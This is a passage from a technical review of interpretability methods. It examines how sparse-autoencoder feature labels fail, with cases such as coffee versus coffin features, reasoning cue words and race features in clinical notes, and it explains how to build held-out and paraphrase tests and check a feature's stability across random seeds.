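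Some directions did keep their meaning across all four collections of sentences, though most of the apparent meanings were specific to one. The team sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so a few of the meanings reflect the model rather than a particular collection. A random ordering of five groups rises or falls steadily 1.7% of the time, so this would happen in four independent collections about once in 13 million.

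### Testing labels on new text

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its label, and scored the label by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8, a score that only 0.6% of labels reached.

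They tested each label in two ways. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label should cover and put each into a sentence. The team also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether these fitted the label. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the phrases its label covered, and only 50% of the texts that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not one about Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

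A label could score well and still be this inaccurate because the scoring used only ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". All five top passages contain "2000", so they fit the label. The scoring can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, higher scores did not go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

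The labels were also poor guides to what the neurons do. The team copied neurons' activations from one prompt to another, for instance between questions about the capitals of different countries, to see whether the answer changed to match. Choosing neurons by label changed the answer about as often as choosing them at random, except for labels about numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked much better, so some neurons did carry the information, but the labels were mostly not a good way to find them.

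### Pieces of words

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs. But SAE features get their labels in much the same way as neurons do. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the best-known results from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used openly available SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by another language model.

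The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. It became more active as test sentences became more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". However, the feature did not activate on some coffee words, including "ristretto" and "crema".

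A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", activating on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "the word 'Morocco'" also activated on "morsel" and "morals". These features resemble the GPT-2 features for "oph" and "cor" described earlier, but the Morocco feature comes from layer 18 of 32, so such features are not confined to the first and last layers.

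Other labels were wrong about context. A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" activated just as readily on the exposure of a photograph. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" activated after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. A feature for discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

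Labels also failed to separate similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, with different emphases such as café culture or wine. Ronge and his co-authors chose ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all the terms. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active on its own terms, after allowing for differences in scale. Only two of the five were. The labels therefore gave researchers little reason to choose one of these features over the others.

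Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their study shows that bad labels are easy to find but does not estimate how common they are. In some of their examples, the label matched the activations but steering did something unexpected, a separate problem that a later section covers.

### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

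Some researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem step by step. They keep the features that are much more active on the step-by-step text. This uses far more evidence than a single showcase prompt, but step-by-step text also differs from ordinary text in its wording, because it contains many phrases like "wait", "let's" and "therefore".

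Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the two. They studied six open models in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each combination, they ranked features by how strongly their activations distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text, and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text.

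Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active, counting responses as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If we count only responses of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range falls to between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations that the paper covers in most detail. The team tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response, so a feature had to respond to only one of them. Even on the stricter count, inserting a few words activated many of the supposed reasoning features.

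For the features that did not respond to inserted words, the team used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for counterexamples. They had it generate hypotheses about what activated each feature, write ordinary text that matched them, and reword reasoning text to avoid the pattern while keeping the meaning. Ordinary text counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and reworded reasoning did if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per feature, none of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

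The result of zero out of 248 should be read with some caution, because ten rounds give a capable model many chances to find a counterexample to a feature's label. The paper reports no comparison with features that have simple, well-supported labels, and some of those might also fail. For example, the coffee feature in layer 18 could appear to fail if someone reworded a passage to mention only ristretto and crema. Ma and colleagues also note that they tested whether single features represent reasoning and nothing else. A feature could still respond to both a cue word and reasoning, or the model could spread reasoning over many features.

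They also steered three of the top features in one model. On two benchmarks of hard maths and science questions, accuracy stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. They call the changes minimal in the abstract, which seems inconsistent with that drop. But a fall in accuracy does not show that a feature represents reasoning, since strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

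Ma and her or his co-authors offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find cue words more easily than reasoning. Suppose the model's activation on a reasoning passage is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every passage. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as the phrasing and how the steps are divided. It is random, has an average squared length of one, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions.

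The penalty on active features, with strength $\lambda$, reduces the size of every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so most of it survives. The rest consists of many small components, and nearly all of them disappear. The expected squared length that survives from this part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

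For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with 100 directions besides the cue. The two parts are then equally large on average. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75, which preserves 56% of its squared length. For the other part, $u = 2.5$, so at most 1.4% is preserved.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty. It also assumes that whatever the passages share beyond the cue has no direction of its own. If reasoning did have a stable direction, an SAE could represent it with as little penalty as the word "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it does not show whether models represent reasoning in this scattered way.

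### Features in a hospital

The BERT study found that a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the collection of text used to examine it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) saw the same thing in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, when they applied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models to hospital discharge summaries. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it often activated on replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another feature, labelled as being about highway development, responded to blood vessels and dialysis, probably because "bypass" is also a surgical term. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from clinical text, and these fitted much better.

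They then looked for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The strongest predictor in both models was a feature for the term "African-American". For a randomly chosen Black patient and white patient, this feature is more active on the Black patient's notes 63% of the time in the 2-billion-parameter model and 72% of the time in the 9-billion-parameter one. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the feature responds to more than explicit labels. It also activated on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

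These activations could mean that the label was too narrow, or that the model associates Black patients with drugs and crime. Steering supports the second interpretation. Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, and most answers now described the patient as Black. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by less than 10 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

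If the feature carries the association, removing the feature should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task, in which the models invented short descriptions of patients with a given condition. In more realistic tasks, the models read a real patient's hospital notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of the condition. The notes came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The racial gap is how much the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No" differs between the two versions.

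| Condition | Invented patients who were Black | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes | After ablation | Racial gap with real notes | Reduction in the gap after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% | 0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% | 0.51 | 0.05 |

With the invented patients, ablating one feature worked better than telling the model to avoid stereotypes. With the real notes, ablating seven or nine race features at once removed at most about a sixth of the gap. In two further tests, about prescribing pain medication, ablation had no effect. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five realistic tests. Anyone who had seen only the invented patients would have greatly overestimated what the feature could do.

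Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but mixed with medical concepts in longer notes. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it because the tasks also differ in length, in the kind of answer, and in whether the prompt states the patient's race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared matched mortgage applications from Black and white applicants and found no race-related SAE features in four layers of a model, even though steering had indicated that the model represented race.

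### Are the examples or the labels to blame?

Defenders of striking examples can reply that nobody should treat them as proof, but that they are an easy way to get hypotheses about millions of features, and even inaccurate hypotheses can be useful. The evidence supports this. When Huang and colleagues assigned GPT-4's labels to random neurons, the labels predicted almost nothing, so the original labels were much better than guesses. The clinical study also used top examples to find the association with cocaine and incarceration, then tested it by steering. Top examples are a problem when researchers skip that testing, because a striking set is very easy to obtain, as the random directions in BERT showed.

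Some features do behave as their labels suggest. Besides the layer 18 coffee feature, Ronge and his co-authors found features for regret and sadness, for "would have" constructions and for lists that matched their labels both when active and under steering. However, the team tested each of these features on only a few texts, far less testing than the 300 neuron labels received. These results show that some SAE labels are good, but a researcher still needs further tests to know whether a particular label is.

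The size of the dictionary may also be a cause. With too few features, an SAE may have to combine things that a larger one would separate, such as the two senses of "exposure". The dictionaries in the Llama, reasoning and clinical studies had between about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer, while Anthropic's largest had 34 million. Anthropic found that a single San Francisco feature in its smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in its largest, so a larger dictionary might well have put coffee and coffins in separate features.

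Two results suggest that a larger dictionary alone would not be enough. The Llama dictionary had five coffee features in one layer, and their labels did not reliably distinguish them. More features would mean more labels that are easy to confuse. In the theoretical model of reasoning, the cue dominates even when the dictionary contains every direction it needs. None of these studies repeated its tests on a dictionary with millions of features, so the question remains open.

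The reply with the most direct support is that the features are fine but their labels are wrong. The vehicle-repair feature seems to respond consistently to replacing parts, in cars and in patients, so a broader label would cover both. The coffin feature is also consistent if we describe it as responding to "coff", and suppressing it had the effect this description predicts. Better labels would fix many of the failures in this section.

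But a more accurate label can also make a feature less interesting. We learn nothing about how the model represents coffee from a feature for "coff", and little about how it reasons from a feature for "Let's break down". Suppose the eye feature in the ophthalmologist example turned out to respond to the letters "oph". The feature might still help to produce the answer, but we could no longer explain that answer by saying that the model combines the concepts of eyes and physicians.

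## How is a held-out test built?

A feature that responds to the letters "oph" and one that responds to eyes can look identical on the showcase prompt. They should behave differently on other prompts, so a researcher can tell them apart using a held-out set of prompts that played no part in choosing the feature. The researcher writes down the claim, splits the prompts into two parts, makes every choice on one part, and runs the other part once. Splitting the prompts is the hardest step, because two prompts can use different words and still be nearly the same test.

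### Writing down the claim

"This feature makes the model name eye doctors" can hardly fail, because it doesn't specify the prompts, the size of the effect or the comparison. A version that could fail might read:

> On English questions about eye medicine that the model answers with "ophthalmologist", setting the eye feature to zero lowers the score of "ophthalmologist" relative to "oncologist" by at least 0.3 logits on average. On questions about skin, hearts and bones, setting the same feature to zero changes the score of the right answer relative to "oncologist" by less than 0.1 logits.

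This claim covers any wording of the eye question, but not other medical specialties. The figure of 0.3 is a judgement about how large an effect would be worth describing. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the held-out results, to avoid the temptation to fit it to them.

The claim also needs a rule for excluding prompts. If the model would have answered "optician" anyway, the prompt falls outside the claim, and a researcher can reasonably drop it. But the rule may use only the model's behaviour without the intervention, because dropping prompts where the ablation "behaved strangely" removes failures from the results.

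### Splitting by template, word and source

Suppose a researcher writes ten sentence templates and fills each with 20 eye terms, such as "cataract", "retina" and "glaucoma", to make 200 prompts. They randomly assign half to the selection set and the rest to the held-out set. Nearly every held-out prompt then shares its template with some selection prompts and its term with others. A feature that responds only to "cataract", or to a phrase in one template, will have about the same effect in both halves, so the test will seem to confirm whatever the researcher believed about it.

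The solution is to split the templates and terms instead of the sentences. Five templates and ten terms go to selection, and the other five templates and ten terms go to the held-out set. The two sets have 50 prompts each and share no templates or terms. The remaining 100 prompts belong to neither set because each combines a template from one with a term from the other. After the final test, they can help locate the cause of a failure. If the effect appears with held-out terms in selection templates but not with selection terms in held-out templates, the failure probably comes from the templates' wording.

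The source of the prompts matters too, because prompts written by one author or generated by one language model share habits that nobody has listed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. To avoid testing only on prompts with the same habits, they kept new jailbreaks for the final test. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector. The probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks, so SAE features had almost no room to do better. For the eye feature, the researcher could select the feature using exam questions and test it on referral letters.

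### Choosing, freezing and running once

The researcher makes every choice on the selection set, including the features, layer, token position, steering strength and comparison word. If there are many options, it helps to set aside a third group of prompts, called a validation set, to choose between the finalists. The researcher then saves the choices, analysis code and pass mark in a dated file before running the held-out set. The effect will normally be smaller on the held-out set than on the selection set, according to the shrinkage formula given earlier.

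Using the held-out set only once matters as much as keeping it separate. If a researcher tries ten worthless pairs on it, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testing a narrower claim suggested by a failure requires new prompts, as with the surgery condition earlier, and so does testing a small repair such as moving to the next layer.

### An example with 32,000 prompts

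The intervention experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, is a good model for a held-out test. Its task is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys near the cabinet", the verb should be "are", to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. Delisle and Tan combined ten sentence templates with 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, each in the singular and the plural, which makes $10 \times 80 \times 40 = 32{,}000$ prompts. Each of the five stages has its own templates and words.

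Each trial involves three versions of a sentence. The donor differs from the original in the number of the subject, so it needs the other verb. The control differs only in the number of the distractor, so it needs the same verb. The edit copies the activations of a few selected features $J$ from the donor into the original:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\sum_{j\in J}\left[z_j(\mathbf{h}_{donor}) - z_j(\mathbf{h})\right]\mathbf{d}_j$$

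Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation vector, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. At $\lambda = 1$ the features take the values they have in the donor. The trial succeeds if copying from the donor switches which of "is" and "are" the model gives the higher probability, and copying from the control does not. The control rules out edits that flip the verb whenever any noun changes.

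For each model, Delisle and Tan ranked the SAE features by how much ablating them damaged the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. They then searched the top 50 for the five that worked best on the selection prompts. The features chosen this way failed completely on the test prompts in four of five models.

The ranking was the cause. In many models, a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance, up to 99.9%. An SAE tends to rebuild this direction from dozens of features whose other components cancel out. Ablating one of these features disrupts the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions in general, so these features rise to the top of the ranking whether or not they relate to grammar. Delisle and Tan then excluded the features aligned with that direction and repeated the search.

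| Model | Original top 50 | Filtered top 50 | Filtered, double strength | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 78.7% | 0% |

The random features went through the same search, so the search alone does not explain the successes. The verb stayed the same after at least 98% of the control edits. This result is informative only where the donor edit works, because an edit that does nothing always leaves the verb unchanged.

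In Pythia-1.4B, the filtered features switched the verb in about a third of the test sentences. Someone who showed only one of those sentences could have presented the features as a full account of how the model handles agreement. The results also depend heavily on strength. Halving it brought the success rate below 1% in every model, while doubling it raised GPT-2's rate from 9% to 49%. Delisle and Tan report the results at $\lambda = 1$ as their main finding. Choosing double strength after seeing this table would amount to tuning on the test set.

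The control also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the feature marks any plural noun. Such a feature could pass because the donor edit would change it at the subject, the control edit would change it at the distractor, and later layers could then compute which noun governs the verb. So passing doesn't establish that the feature represents "plural subject".

In a variant of the experiment, Delisle and Tan compared agreement with a second task, in which the model must predict who receives something. For example, the answer after "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" is "Ana". They searched the filtered top 50 separately for each task. Success on agreement was 34% in GPT-2, 67% in Pythia-1.4B and 77% in Gemma-2-2B, but on the second task it was only 12%, 0.4% and 3%. A procedure for choosing features can itself fail to generalise to a new task, even when the researcher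 reapplies it carefully.

### From new wording to a new dataset

Held-out prompts can differ from the selection prompts a little or a lot. A researcher could test the eye feature with the five changes below, listed roughly in order of difficulty.

| What changes | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cataract surgery is the job of an" | The feature depends on a phrase in the showcase prompt |
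| Entities | Glaucoma or a torn retina instead of cataracts | It responds to cataracts, not to eyes in general |
| Task format | A multiple-choice question, or a list of symptoms to match with a department | Its effect is limited to completing definitions |
| Dataset | Referral letters written by doctors | It relies on something peculiar to the researcher's own prompts |
| Dictionary | An SAE trained again from a different random start | It is a product of one training run |

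Passing a test with new wording is weak evidence that a feature will also pass tests with harder changes, as a study of a more abstract concept found. The next section explains how to reword examples without changing their meaning.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from what the model has been told or already knows. They used Google's Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 features. They selected features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Half of these questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. For each feature, they fitted a simple rule that predicted answerability from the feature's activation on the last token. They kept the features that predicted best and tested them on 1,800 other SQuAD questions. The best single features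 were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe on the whole activation vector reached 85% to 90%.

The team then rewrote the instruction around the passage in five ways, for example as "Please read this passage and respond to the query that follows". Neither the features nor the probe was sensitive to the changes. If the study had stopped there, readers would naturally have concluded that Gemma has a feature for answerability that is unaffected by rewording.

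Results on four other datasets were much less consistent. On SQuAD-style questions about very short passages, a few of the top features matched the probe. On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly. The third dataset gives the values of some variables and asks for a result that may depend on a variable whose value is not given. Several features from layer 31 of the model did well on it, but features from layer 20 did considerably worse. The last dataset asks for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name. A few features from layer 31 did well on it, although the probe did badly.

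According to the abstract of the workshop version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the features' transfer ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Heindrich's report to the project's funder, *understanding sae features using sparse feature circuits*, adds that no feature reliably beat the probe on all the new datasets.

Suitable features did exist, because when the team searched on each dataset separately, they found a single feature with over 80% accuracy every time. But in layer 20, the features that worked for equations and celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search had found. The apparent answerability feature was at least partly a feature for the kind of unanswerable question that SQuAD contains. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Searching on the yes-or-no questions instead of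 SQuAD mostly made transfer worse. All the unanswerable items in that dataset pair a question with the passage from a similar item, so a search there can easily find a feature for mismatched pairs.

Some of the top SQuAD features did transfer well to one dataset or another, but selecting them for that reason would turn the new datasets into selection data, and the chosen features would need another dataset to test them. The study also covers only one concept in one family of models, and it measures whether features detect answerability, not whether they affect what the model does with an unanswerable question. Like the SAE features, the probes did not generalise reliably, and their accuracy on new datasets varied widely depending on which SQuAD questions were used to train them.

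### Tests that a wrong explanation would pass

A held-out set can be completely separate and still be useless if a feature with a much simpler meaning would also pass. This happened with a demonstration in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their online biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 63% accurate on balanced test data. They then read through the SAE features that mattered most to the classifier, ablated 55 that seemed to be about gender, and trained it further. Its accuracy rose to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

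Biographies indicate gender mostly through a few words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", so this held-out result may be weaker than it looks, even though the test data differed from the training data in the way that mattered. Ten of the 55 features came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet used any context. Later experiments ablated these ten features and the other 45 separately, without the further training.

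| Features ablated | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| The ten token-level features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 deeper features | 84% | 58.5% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier classified least accurately, for example male nurses. Ten features that could only be responding to individual tokens did better than 45 that might have represented something more abstract. Deleting the pronouns and gendered titles from the training text, which requires no features, gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, when the classifier read an earlier layer. When it read the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deletion gave 86.5%.

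This dataset could not distinguish a feature for the concept of gender from a feature for the word "she". That doesn't show that the method is bad, and later studies have had promising results with similar methods on harder data.

A researcher can check for this problem in advance by running the planned test on a deliberately simple alternative. For the eye feature, this could be a feature for the token "eye" or for the letters "oph". If the alternative also passes, the test needs harder prompts. Some should describe eye disease without any obvious eye word ("everything looks foggy, and headlights have halos around them"), and others should use eye words outside medicine ("the eye of the storm"). Random features are a weaker comparison. They scored zero in every model Delisle and Tan tested, but even a feature for "she" would have beaten them by a wide margin on the biographies.

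### Training the dictionary again

The changes to the prompts all leave the dictionary unchanged, but SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights give a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionaries differ. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise their total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

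Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. For smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, and even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Shared features had better labels on average, but some features with good labels were not shared. For example, one Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations well, but the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words.

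The stability of features depends on the type of SAE and on how the features are chosen. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on activation, the kind described at the start, gave more stable features than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. Delisle and Tan found that in five models with very large activations, between 43 and 48 of the 50 features with the greatest ablation effect had no match in another dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Ranking features by effect, which sounds more rigorous than ranking by activity, can therefore select features that are less reproducible than a random sample.

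Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared feature. For an SAE design related to TopK on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then to 28.9%. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Yet the SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not mean that the features would stay the same with more training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

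Ghosh and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the physician feature. In the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, a feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, disease and research. Both pairings matched it with the same feature in the reference SAE, but the similarity was only moderate, and the reference feature responded to mathematical expressions, code and numbered lists. Ghosh and colleagues advise researchers to check reproducibility explicitly whenever they study a single feature.

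The most useful check is whether editing the counterpart has the same effect. Delisle and Tan took the five features selected for subject–verb agreement in one dictionary, replaced each with its closest match in another, and ran the edit again at the same strength. With the filtered features, which had close matches, average success in Pythia-1.4B was 31.9% both before and after the transfer, and in GPT-2 it fell from 9.0% to 8.6%. For the eye feature, the researcher would find its nearest match in a second dictionary, keep all the frozen settings, and run the held-out prompts with it.

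If the eye feature has no match, the ablation results from the first dictionary are still correct, because removing that direction from the model's activations did lower the score of "ophthalmologist". But the missing match weakens the claim that the model itself has an eye feature, since a different random seed would have divided up the same activations differently. The information may still be there, spread over several features. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that individual features often fail to recur, while the larger subspaces they span mostly do. A feature that does recur can still have the wrong label.

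### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the claimed effect appears on a share $p$ of the prompts in its range. The chance of seeing it on all of $n$ independent prompts is $p^n$. The usual 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

One success in one trial gives a lower bound of 5% on the success rate, so the result is compatible with an effect that is absent from 19 prompts out of 20. Even this assumes that the researcher picked the prompt before knowing the result, which is rarely true of a showcase example. Ten successes in ten trials raise the bound to 74%, and 30 in 30 raise it to about 90%. Claiming an effect on at least 95% of prompts takes 59 successes without a failure. A few failures lower the bound considerably, and 27 successes in 30 trials give only 76%.

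These figures assume independent prompts, and counting prompts from one template as independent is the pseudoreplication described earlier. Let $m$ be the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. Then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Sixty prompts in six groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, count as $60/5.5 \approx 11$.

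| Templates | Prompts per template | Effective number at $\rho = 0.5$ | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 76% |
| 6 | 100 | 12 | 78% |
| 10 | 6 | 17 | 84% |
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 93% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 95% |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same six templates barely increases the effective number of prompts, because that number can never exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$. Thirty templates with two prompts each are far better than six with a hundred, and usually less work to run.

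The main weakness of the agreement experiment is that it has only ten templates for five stages, an average of two each. If the correlation within a template is 0.5, two templates provide no more information than four independent prompts, however many nouns go into them. For the later variant, Delisle and Tan give a 95% interval of 33.6 to 36.5 percentage points for the improvement in GPT-2 after filtering. They calculated it by resampling sentences within each template, so it reflects the uncertainty from sampling sentences but not from the choice of templates. It also comes from a single SAE, and in the main experiment, success in GPT-2 ranged from 3% to 18% across three SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

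A test set of 1,800 questions is enough to estimate the answerability features' accuracy on SQuAD to within about two percentage points, but their transfer to new datasets was tested on only four.

A researcher who doesn't know $\rho$ can average the effect within each template and treat those averages as the data. If the feature had no effect, each average would be as likely to be positive as negative, and five templates would all come out positive about 3% of the time. With four templates this would happen about 6% of the time, so this test needs at least five templates to pass the usual 5% threshold.

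The number of prompts needed also depends on the size of the effect. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.6 logits between prompts, it takes about nine independent prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 logits, and about 56 to detect one of 0.2. The pair chosen on the showcase prompt alone had an expected average effect of about 0.2, so a test with a handful of templates would probably miss it. A researcher who reports that such a pair failed should therefore also give the interval for its effect, so readers can see whether the test ruled out a useful effect or was too small to detect one.

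## How is a paraphrase test built, and what have such tests found?

A paraphrase test uses rewordings of the showcase prompt, which keep its meaning, and near misses, which keep most of its words but change the meaning. The feature should act on the rewordings as it did on the original. On the near misses, it should stay inactive or have no effect. Rewording is the easiest change to make in a held-out test, and a feature may pass and still fail on a new dataset, as the answerability features did. But a feature that fails the paraphrase test can't support a claim much wider than the showcase prompt.

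The test needs both rewordings and near misses. Let $s$ be the share of rewordings on which a feature is active, and $q$ the share of near misses on which it is active. A feature that is always active has $s = 1$, so it would pass a test that used only rewordings. The Llama feature labelled as climate change, which is active on more than 96% of tokens, would pass almost any such test. A feature that is never active has $q = 0$, so it would pass a test that used only near misses. The difference $s - q$ is zero for both features, and it is close to 1 only for a feature that follows the meaning.

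### A small test set for the eye-doctor prompt

The showcase prompt was "The doctor who examines eyes and operates on cataracts is called an". The table gives four rewordings and four near misses, with the behaviour the two labels predict.

| Prompt | Expected answer | Eye feature | Physician feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor who examines eyes and operates on cataracts goes by the title of" | ophthalmologist | Active | Active |
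| "The doctor who tests people's sight and operates on cataracts is called an" | ophthalmologist | Active | Active |
| "Which doctor examines eyes and operates on cataracts? The answer is an" | ophthalmologist | Active | Active |
| "El médico que examina los ojos y opera las cataratas es un" | oftalmólogo | Active | Active |
| "The doctor who examines skin and operates on moles is called a" | dermatologist | Silent | Active |
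| "The doctor who examines glands and treats diabetes is called an" | endocrinologist | Silent | Active |
| "The craftsman who grinds lenses and fits them into spectacles is called an" | optician | Not counted | Silent |
| "The craftsman who grinds lenses and fits them into telescopes is called an" | optician | Silent | Silent |

The first rewording removes "an", in case the article contributed to the result. The Spanish version also helps with this, because "un" comes before masculine nouns whatever sound they begin with. "Oftalmólogo" also lacks the letters "oph", so a feature for those letters should lose its effect in Spanish, while a feature for eyes should keep it. The claim written down for the held-out test covered only English questions, so a failure in Spanish would rule out a broader claim but not that one.

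A near miss for one feature can be an ordinary positive case for the other. A dermatologist is a physician, so the skin prompt should turn off only the eye feature. That prompt also has to end in "a", so it changes both the topic and the article. The set therefore includes the gland prompt, which keeps the article the same. Spectacles are related to eyes, but it isn't clear whether an eye feature should respond to them. The researcher should decide before running the test to leave doubtful cases like this out of the count.

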